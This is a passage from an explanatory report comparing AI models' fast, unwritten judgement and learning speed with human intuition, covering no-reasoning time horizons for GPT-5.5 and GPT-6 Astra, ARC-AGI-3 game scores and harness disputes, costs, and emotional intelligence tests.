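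The researchers summarised each model's results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR, which evaluates AI models, had introduced the measure for software tasks. To calculate it, researchers record how long each question takes a person and how often the model answers it correctly. They fit an S-shaped curve and read off the time at which success falls to 50%. A model with a horizon of three minutes may answer in a second or two, because the horizon measures how hard the questions are for people.

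The human times are the weakest part of the method. Some benchmarks came with recorded times. For others, the researchers ran small trials, letting people use a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. For the rest, they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times after seeing examples of real ones. The horizons grew at roughly the same rate when the researchers used only the questions with measured times.

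The researchers also tried a measure that doesn't depend on how long humans take. They had OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini attempt each question eight times and counted the tokens in its shortest successful piece of reasoning. GPT-5.5 could immediately answer half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens, or roughly a thousand words.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes in human time. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, an earlier study of mathematics alone, found a similar horizon of 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Both studies used human times estimated by a model.

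The models' results partly reflect memory, since a model can recall a formula that a person without reference books may spend minutes reconstructing. Ward and colleagues accept that some of their questions test recall, though they included many that depend on reasoning. Even so, the people in these trials deliberated, using paper and pencil, while the models were not allowed to. If the people had had to answer at a glance, they would presumably have done very badly on most of the questions.

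### Fast and slow thinking improved at different rates

Between 2019 and April 2026, the horizon without written reasoning doubled every 373 days. METR had found that the horizon doubled every 182 days on software tasks, where models could reason in writing and act in many steps. Over three years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 8 and the second by about 65.

This suggests that learned systems improved faster at slow thinking than at fast judgement, which counts against the view that they acquire fast judgement best. Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separated after GPT-4 came out in 2023, and they attribute most of the later progress to written reasoning. That is plausible, because a model that writes can start a new forward pass from each intermediate result, as often as the problem requires.

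The content of a model's written reasoning matters too. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that cut off models' reasoning at various points and made them answer immediately from what they had. The more of the reasoning a model had, the more accurate its answer was. Most of the gain came from relevant content, and little from extra length or from text that merely sounded like reasoning.

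Still, the gap between doubling times of 373 and 182 days is less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for the slower trend runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182. The tasks also differed, since METR's trend covers software work and Ward and colleagues mostly used short questions. But their separate trends for each subject also have doubling times longer than 182 days, ranging from 246 to 387. Within months, a new model was far above the trend.

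### The estimate for GPT-6 Astra

The trend implied a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. In September 2026 the same group tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks, instructing it to "emit the final answer as the very first token". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. At the old rate, the horizon would have taken about two years and eight months to grow from three minutes to 19.

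The estimate is uncertain because the questions were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need questions that it fails, and the benchmarks had few long tasks. A curve fitted to the actual results gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit.

The researchers therefore added ten benchmarks that don't exist. They supposed that these contained tasks taking people between 2 and 96 hours, and that Astra would fail every one. The horizon then fell to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The fitted curve is

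$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{0.554}}, \qquad h = 18.7 \text{ minutes},$$

where *p* is the chance of success, after an allowance for lucky guesses, on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t/h* is 1 and *p* is one half. For a task of a minute and a half,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (1.5/18.7)^{0.554}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.247} \approx 0.80.$$

The exponent sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an exponent of 0.554, success falls slowly, so a model with a horizon of 19 minutes can still get a sixth of one-minute questions wrong. The table compares this curve with the one fitted to the real results alone, which has an *h* of 150 minutes and an exponent of 0.276.

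| Time a person needs | Success, with the hypothetical tasks | Success, real results only |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 seconds | 93% | 87% |
| 1 minute | 84% | 80% |
| 18.7 minutes | 50% | 64% |
| 1 hour | 34% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 42% |

The two curves are nearly the same for short tasks. Success falls to 80% at a task length of 1.5 minutes on one curve and 1 minute on the other, although the lengths at which it falls to 50% differ by more than two hours. Short tasks matter most for a comparison with human intuition, and the invented benchmarks make little difference there.

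The estimate for long tasks depends almost entirely on the hypothetical benchmarks that Astra is assumed to fail. A reader asked what evidence there was that Astra would fail every one, since the fitted curve implied otherwise. The researchers replied that they could learn little from a curve fitted mostly to perfect scores, and that Astra already fails many shorter puzzles. The horizon is 1.6 hours if they assume one hypothetical benchmark of 32-hour tasks, and 13 minutes if they assume 20 that start at one hour. If they instead drop the benchmarks that Astra has nearly mastered, it is about 9 minutes, which is probably too low. They also cite a figure of 30 minutes from the UK's AI Security Institute, based on mathematics alone.

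Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is better established than its horizon. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average across all 37. A small part of this lead may come from the prompt, because the researchers reworded it for Astra and found that the new wording helped.

One way round the problem is to build harder questions and leave human times out altogether. Neel Nanda's *nocot-bench* (2026) ranks 278 models this way. A program generates most of the questions, so the same kind of puzzle can come in five or six degrees of difficulty. The chance that a model answers correctly is

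$$P = c + (1 - c) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}},$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *c* is the score that guessing would give. If guessing gives 25% and the model's ability equals the difficulty, it succeeds 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of the time. When the easier questions no longer separated the top 35 models, Nanda added harder ones, but kept a level of difficulty only if at least two models clearly beat guessing on it. Across 272 models, the ranking by ability almost exactly matches the ranking by time horizon. That suggests that horizons order models well, even where the number of minutes is doubtful.

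Astra appears to be the latest model with a published horizon of this kind, so the best models may already exceed the September figure.

### What Astra can do at a glance

The model's performance is also uneven, which a single horizon doesn't show. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly without written reasoning.

| Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
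| Physical intuition | 99% | 100% |
| False beliefs | 59% | 99% |
| Cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Grid puzzles with an unstated rule | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

The false-belief questions are based on a psychological test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that she can believe something false. Most adults can answer at once. GPT-5.5 answered only 59% correctly without written reasoning, and Astra almost never failed. Astra also got all 48 questions about physical intuition right, but GPT-5.5 had missed almost none, so that benchmark was too easy to show progress.

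Sudoku and KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic added, take many steps that depend on one another. Each digit placed limits where others can go, so one early mistake spoils the rest. People can't solve these puzzles at a glance either, and in this respect Astra's strengths loosely resemble those of human intuition. But people can't solve competition mathematics at a glance, while the answer to a crossword clue often comes to them immediately.

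The horizons for individual benchmarks differ even more. Astra's horizon is about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, a minute and a half for sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen. Of the benchmarks where Astra's results were mixed enough to allow a separate estimate, half had horizons below two or three minutes.

Immediate answers start to fail when a question chains several facts together. In one series of questions, the model must name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question describes the city less directly. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered every version 20 or 50 times without written reasoning.

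| How the question identifies the city | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belgrade | 30% | 100% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| The same, for the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, for the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

To answer the first version, the model has to recall the inventor, count the letters and find the element. The last version requires three more facts, none of them obscure. The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It had apparently learned to take several steps in a single forward pass, but about six was close to its limit.

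A person who knew the facts could answer the last version in under two minutes. On the fitted curve, Astra should succeed at a two-minute task 78% of the time, but it succeeded at this one 20% of the time. The curve averages over many kinds of question, and long chains are harder for a model than other questions that take a person the same amount of time.

### Going through the layers twice

Chains of facts may be hard because of the order in which a network's layers run. Suppose the early layers hold the names of airports, but the network works out that the city is Belgrade only in a later layer. By then it has passed the layers where it could have looked up the airport. If it could write "Belgrade", it could use the name in its next forward pass, but a model that must answer at once doesn't get another pass.

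A looped network gets round this by sending its internal results back through the same layers before it produces a token. The small Chinese model Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, runs through its 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 steps with the parameters of 22. On the second run, it can look up facts about something it identified on the first. A loop also carries more information than a written token does, because it passes on the network's whole internal state. In experiments, looping improved models' results on multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much knowledge they could store.

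Press reports attributed Astra's ability to looping, which OpenAI had not confirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the number of consecutive steps per token has at most doubled since 2023. Depth alone then can't explain how much better Astra's immediate answers are, and training must have taught it to use its steps better. This is roughly what we would expect from the hundred-step argument, which implies that networks were deep enough for fast judgement long ago.

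Another way to give a model more computation is to add meaningless text, or "filler", to the question. Models from before 2024 gained nothing from this, but as Greenblatt found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, many newer ones do better at mathematics with it. When the Think Fast researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem, Astra's score rose from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contain no hints, but the network processes all its input tokens in parallel, so each extra token gives it room for another partial calculation that it can use in its answer. Filler lets a network do more at once, whereas looping lets it do more steps in a row. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where Astra already scored 89%, filler added less than four percentage points.

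### Human errors

If models had intuition in the human sense, they might also make the mistakes that human intuition makes. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then

$$x + (x + 1) = 1.10, \qquad x = 0.05.$$

GPT-3 often gave the ten-cent answer too. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that OpenAI's early models made more of these human-like errors as they grew, and that the errors largely disappeared with the first ChatGPT models. Those models usually worked through the problem in writing, but they stayed accurate when the researchers prevented this, so their immediate answers had also improved. Some of the improvement may be memory, since the solution to the bat-and-ball problem is all over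 the internet, although the researchers also wrote new versions.

Newer models still have biases, and written reasoning does not simply remove them. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 software agents shop in a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each chose one product from each of six categories. Some agents saw an ordinary shop, while others found a product already selected or saw a cue about what other people chose. The models had reasoning turned off in half of the design and set to high in the other half.

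Preselecting a product and showing what other people chose both swayed the agents. With reasoning turned on, the agents were less likely to keep the preselected product, mostly in each company's larger model, but more likely to follow other people, mostly in its smaller one. Preselection gives a shopper no reason to want a product, so an agent that thinks about its choice can easily dismiss it. Other people's choices do look like a reason, and an agent looking for reasons may give them too much weight.

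People's first answers are also easily swayed by what they have just heard, and something similar happens to models. In the experiment with interrupted reasoning, the researchers sometimes gave a strong model the start of a weaker model's mistaken reasoning. The strong model often corrected the mistake if it could keep reasoning, but often repeated it if it had to answer at once.

These similarities are in behaviour, and Halimeh and colleagues don't claim that the agents have a System 1 or a System 2. Models and people can make similar mistakes for different reasons. GPT-3 may have answered "ten cents" because it had learned from text by people who make that mistake, whereas people make it because the easy subtraction comes to mind first.

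### Is a fast answer an intuition?

A model's immediate answer meets the first half of the definition of intuition because it comes quickly. It roughly meets the second half too, because any explanation the model writes afterwards may be as unreliable as the nurse's.

Simon's idea of intuition as recognition fits only some of these answers. When Astra picks a good chess move at once, it may be recognising a familiar pattern, as a grandmaster does. When it gets from Einstein's birthplace to a chemical element, it is probably taking several steps in order without writing them down, and taking those steps would count as deliberation in a person. Its fast answers therefore include some silent reasoning as well as recognition, and the time horizon doesn't separate the two.

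These questions have the same limit as Meehl's formulas as a test of the nurse's kind of judgement, because someone has already supplied the relevant facts. A model answering a question about Sally's marble is told who was in the room and when, but the nurse often has to notice a change in a patient while doing something else.

### Seconds

Models answer in far less time than their horizons suggest. By Roitman's figures, a typical language model takes half a second to five seconds to make a simple decision. If GPT-5.5 is typical in this respect, it is 36 to 360 times as fast as a person on a question that takes the person three minutes.

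People and models are much closer in speed on judgements that people make at a glance. People name a picture in about half a second. A typical language model takes about as long at its fastest and up to ten times as long at its slowest. Here the first half of premise 3 is partly true, at least for large general models, but it is false for small specialised models and for Ace, which all respond in less than a tenth of a second.

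A machine that judges quickly can also still be slow at a whole job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives simulated timings for a benchmark of office-style tasks, which the model does by looking at a computer screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and succeeded at 72.6% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded at 65.7%. Each task takes many looks, decisions and clicks, and the model may reason in writing along the way, so even short delays add up.

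How much a delay matters depends on the work. A monitoring program that takes five seconds to read a patient's chart is at no disadvantage compared with a nurse who visits every hour. In a conversation, a five-second pause before each reply would be obvious, and the other person might take it for doubt or coldness.

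## How quickly models learn an unfamiliar task

Premise 3 also includes the claim that people need less experience than machines to become good at something new. Sutskever told Patel that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and gave the example of a teenager, who can learn to drive in about ten hours. The teenager doesn't need an outside score for each manoeuvre, because she senses at once how badly she is driving and can correct herself.

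Sutskever also compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks models are like the first student, because companies train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

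The ten hours leave out a lot of earlier experience. By the age of 16, someone awake for 16 hours a day has spent about 93,000 hours seeing and moving around. Sutskever recalled that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. He thinks evolution may also have given people a large head start in seeing and moving, the faculties premise 1 is about.

But evolution can hardly have prepared people for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. If people learn these from little experience too, they may have a better way of learning, as Erdil also concluded. Their advantage would then not depend on abilities that evolved long ago, and engineers who found an equally good method could use it for almost anything. Sutskever thinks the human example proves such a method exists, but he added that it may be harder to reproduce if neurons do more computation than researchers assume.

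### Learning in training and learning within a task

A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn within a task by reading what has happened so far and keeping notes. Similarly, the nurse needed years to learn what decline looks like, but she can learn in one shift what is normal for a new patient.

Sutskever's comparison is strongest for training. He said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but understands what she knows more deeply. Some researchers are trying to close this gap with small networks. Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The network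 solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles but only 7% of those in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another small model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard by December 2026. People typically solve the easier puzzles in about 30 seconds, so the networks still learn less from the same examples than people do.

The best comparison for learning within a task is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 computer games released in March 2026 by ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. Its designers wanted to measure how much experience a player needs to master a game that nobody has explained.

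### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on a chosen square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can't rely on a door looking like a door or on green meaning "go". The designers did assume that players understand some basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals.

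One of the games, which ARC Prize calls tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover which shape the keys move and where it can go, then how to deal with guards, and then how the patrols move. As in all the games, each level builds on earlier ones. The first level is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and the last ones combine everything the player has learned. Nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished all nine levels.

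ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, according to its report *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. They got one attempt at each game but could restart a level. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says staff prompted players to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. For the 25 public games, the published results add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder.

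### Counting moves

The score measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs compared with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model takes *a*, the level is worth

$$s = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A model that takes ten times as many moves as the baseline scores (1/10)² = 1%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 6 weighted six times as heavily as level 1.

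Suppose a game has six levels. A model matches the baseline on the first two, takes twice as many moves on the next two and never finishes the last two. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.25}{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6} = \frac{4.75}{21} \approx 23\%.$$

It finished two thirds of the levels, but its score is low because it learned slowly and failed where the game became difficult.

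The baseline was originally the second-best human result on each level. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median result among the people who finished the level. The old baseline partly reflected luck, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the smallest number of moves impossible. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player's total for the game below 100%, which is still the most a player can score.

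ARC Prize found that the two changes raised scores by only half a percentage point, but they can matter more to a player near the baseline. If the second-best person took 20 moves and the median person took 28, a model that took 28 would have earned 51% before the change and 100% after it. The median leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it is still a higher standard than the performance of a typical visitor to the testing centre.

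### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When the games came out in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median number of moves, and a model that finished every level just within that limit would have earned 4%. The models were therefore failing to finish most levels.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the best score to 7.8%. That month OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributed part of the poor result to the test's harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. According to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%*, by the Chinese outlet IT之家 (2026), the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past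 moves and brief notes. In long games, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI changed the harness so that it kept the model's reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote a sixth as much. It finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the standard set-up.

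GPT-6 Astra followed in September. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model scored 62.7% on the 55 semi-private games under the standard set-up, in which it carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% when its reasoning state was kept between moves. A run at its highest reasoning setting scored 98.6%. In that run, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level.

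Leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize says it had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines, because it thought even a model that could solve a game would need many more moves to explore it. Programs that try moves more or less blindly still need many more.

Premise 3 was therefore true of learning within a rule-governed game in March 2026, but false by September. Scores have kept rising since. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with the December results that Faisal reports.

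| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### Model or harness?

Some critics attributed most of Astra's score to the harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had played under different conditions. Under the same standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

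Keeping a model's reasoning from one move to the next is a fair correction, because it gives the model no information about a game's rules and puts it on more equal terms with the people tested. The people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, while a model under the standard set-up must work from notes instead. But the harness can't explain everything, because Sol still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games with a set-up similar to the corrected one.

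ARC Prize nevertheless keeps the standard test, because the test gives every company's model the same conditions and because ARC Prize thinks a machine with general intelligence should manage with its own notes. Astra's notes were unusually precise. One game, which only four of the 11 people who tried it finished, has coloured bars that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate. Astra wrote its plans for that game in a shorthand it invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

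These notes look much more like deliberation than intuition. But Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", as long as the harness kept its state between moves. That setting limits hidden reasoning, but a model may still think in its visible replies, so the score doesn't show that Astra played by instinct. This might also explain why, under the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). The standard harness keeps visible replies, so a model that thinks in them may remember more.

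Other harnesses do much more than preserve a model's reasoning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Claude models scored about 99% on the public games this way in July, before Astra came out. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result, whereas people got one attempt. In August NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

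ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of general ability. Designers can study those games in advance, and the foundation has released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves. In early tests, it also found that a harness built around a few games could fail on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's official score is better evidence because it comes from the semi-private games, which are unpublished and differ from the public ones.

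### Experience from before the game

Many of the people had presumably played video games before, and companies may have trained their models on similar games. Sutskever said companies have teams who build new practice tasks for reinforcement learning and sometimes take ideas from the tests they want their models to do well on.

ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number, although nobody had told it which colour each number stood for. The designers made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones partly to prevent such shortcuts, but a company could still invent thousands of other games and train a model on those. A model trained that way would have learned how to learn a new game, which is useful, but its success would be weaker evidence of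 how quickly it could learn something unlike a game.

People also had the advantage of seeing a picture, while the models received a grid of colour numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits performance on these games more than planning does. ARC Prize disagrees in its paper, because models could solve some games through the same interface once they had the right strategy. If perception is a large part of the problem, the low scores in March reflect how poorly models could see the board more than how slowly they learned.

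### Free time and certain rules

The games also put no time pressure on the player, because nothing on the screen changes until the player makes a move, and only moves count towards the score. The designers did this to test reasoning rather than reflexes. A person can stare at the grid for five minutes, or a model can write ten pages of reasoning, without losing points. The score therefore doesn't reflect delays that would matter on a hospital ward, where a patient may get worse while the model thinks.

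ARC Prize did limit time in the competition it ran alongside the official tests. Each entry had nine hours to play the hidden games on one graphics card, with no internet access. There were at least 55 games, so an entry had less than ten minutes per game on average, not far from the 7.4 minutes that the median human attempt took. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an open model that its developer had compressed to fit the card. The system tried a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files. It didn't update its parameters in response to the hidden games, so whatever it learned about them came from its files and the text in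 its context. But Frieder had tuned the system for this competition, and ARC Prize tries to exclude such tuning from its official leaderboard. The entry also played several games at once and had a deadline of hours, so its score doesn't show whether it could respond within seconds.

A more important simplification is that the games are deterministic. *Memento 3* (2026) writes this as

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t),$$

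where *s* is the complete state of the game, *a* is the player's action and *T* is a fixed rule. The same action in the same state always has the same result. If a player guesses that a key moves a block to the left and the block stays still with nothing in its way, one observation is enough to reject the guess. The player may not see the whole state, since the last level of one game hides everything outside a small area, but the hidden part follows fixed rules too.

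Few judgements about people work like this. In the hiring example, a recruiter needed hundreds of cases to detect a useful trait, because many people who had it still failed. The nurse can't reject a warning sign just because one patient who had it recovered. Astra's results show that a model can discover certain rules in fewer moves than a person, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test how it compares when cues are only slightly better than chance. It may do well there too, since computers can easily keep count of many cases.

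The games also have a definite goal, even if the player has to find it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra looked like a real advance. But he questioned how robustly it could model new situations, and suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the world's complexity and that Astra's score doesn't prove general intelligence. It plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require players to invent new ideas. Those tasks could test a further kind of learning, but they would still be quite different from reading a patient's face.

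### What a game costs

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. In the human study, a person cost about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each success. Astra was therefore roughly 27 times as expensive per attempt. Since people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games, a human success cost about

$$\frac{12.78}{0.42} + 5 \approx \$35,$$

which brings the ratio down to about ten. People would probably have cost more per success on the harder private games.

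ARC Prize also estimated what the brain's energy would cost as electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour costs

$$0.020 \text{ kW} \times 1.5 \text{ h} \times \$0.20 = \$0.006.$$

That is 0.067 cents per game over nine games. Astra's price per game is about 500,000 times as high, but a company's price also has to pay for chips, buildings and staff, while the figure for the brain leaves out food, housing and 20 years of upbringing.

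The competition allows a closer comparison of energy use. A graphics card of the kind Frieder used draws up to about 600 watts, so it uses at most 5.4 kilowatt-hours in nine hours. That much electricity costs $1.08, or at most two cents per game across at least 55 games. The card would then use up to about 30 times as much energy as a brain, for a score well below Astra's. People still learn these games with much less energy, but the gap is far smaller than Astra's price suggests.

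Cost also doesn't measure how much experience a learner needs. A model that learns a game in half as many moves as a person has learned it from less experience, even if it used many computers. Cost matters when a hospital is deciding whether to buy the model, but it can fall without any change in how well the model learns.

### Remembering the last job

A person who learns a new job usually also gets better at learning similar jobs. Sutskever thinks this matters more than how many jobs a machine can do at release. He imagines a superintelligent system that starts out like a gifted 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Copies of the system could learn different jobs at once and, as Patel pointed out, combine what they had learned, which people can't do.

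Current models are much weaker at building on their experience. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests whether a model works more efficiently when it can keep what it learned from earlier tasks. The researchers compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with a version that had its memory wiped. On tasks the model had seen before, stored experience reduced the effort by 37% for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 13% for ARC-AGI-3 games, but it didn't reduce the effort on new tasks of either type.

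These are early results for one model, and the researchers tried only fairly simple methods of storing experience on the harder tasks because of the expense, so better methods may do more. But the experiment separates learning one unfamiliar game from using that experience to approach the next game better, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 can hide the difference. Astra can do the first very efficiently, but that alone doesn't mean it can do the second. A nurse who moves to a new ward doesn't know its patients, but she has learned from the old ward what to look for. Kimi's stored experience helped it when the same games came back, but didn't give it a similar head start on new ones.

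## Whether machines can read and sway human feelings

None of the games in ARC-AGI-3 has another person in it, but many of the judgements people make at a glance are about other people. According to premise 4, a machine can't beat people at these judgements unless it has the emotional faculty itself. Being good with feelings involves at least four abilities, which the premise treats as one. The nurse may recognise that a patient is frightened, find words that calm him, persuade him to accept an operation he dreads, and feel for him throughout. Researchers can score a machine on recognising feelings, responding to them, and changing what people feel or do, but they have no agreed test of whether it feels anything. But if premise 4 is true, a machine that feels nothing should not beat people at the three abilities researchers can score.

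### Emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists measure people's emotional intelligence partly with tests that have right and wrong answers. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The expected answer is relief. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original studies.

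| What the test-taker has to do | People | Models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name the feeling a situation causes | 60% | 78% |
| Name a mixture of two feelings | 67% | 85% |
| Choose the best action for someone who is upset | 52% | 78% |
| Choose helpful thoughts about one's own feelings at work | 56% | 86% |
| Choose how to handle a colleague's feelings | 45% | 75% |

Most of the people were students, with some university staff and online workers, so the models beat ordinary test-takers, not therapists. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, because three of the tests are available online in full. But memory is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the models led by 30 percentage points on the test about one's own feelings, whose questions are under copyright, and by only 18 to 26 points on the three online tests. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests,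 which 467 people found about as hard as the originals.

A more serious problem is how the tests decide which answer is right. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. You can listen for a while and risk being late, cancel the meeting and take him for coffee, put him off, bring him along or start planning the handover. Each option represents a style of handling conflict, and a theory of conflict management determines which one is scored as correct. Someone who knew the colleague might have a good reason to choose differently. The tests measure how well a person or a model knows what psychologists believe about emotions. That knowledge is useful, but the tests don't show how a real colleague would react to the choice.

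The questions also describe the situation in words, so, as with Meehl's formulas, somebody else has already done the noticing.

### Faces, voices and moving scenes

People clearly outperformed machines in 2025 when the information came from video. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) used 250 three-second videos of people doing everyday things. At least ten viewers had rated each video for features such as how close the people stood, whether they were communicating and how pleasant the scene was. The researchers ran the videos through more than 350 artificial neural networks and recorded their internal activity. They used 200 of the videos to fit a formula that predicted the ratings from this activity, then tested it on the other 50.

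Networks trained on images or video predicted the layout of a scene well, but did poorly at predicting what the people in it were doing together. Language models did better, but only because they worked from people's descriptions of the videos. Most of the networks were freely available, and some were several years old. Popular Science's *AI still can’t beat humans at reading social cues* notes that the latest models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were not included.

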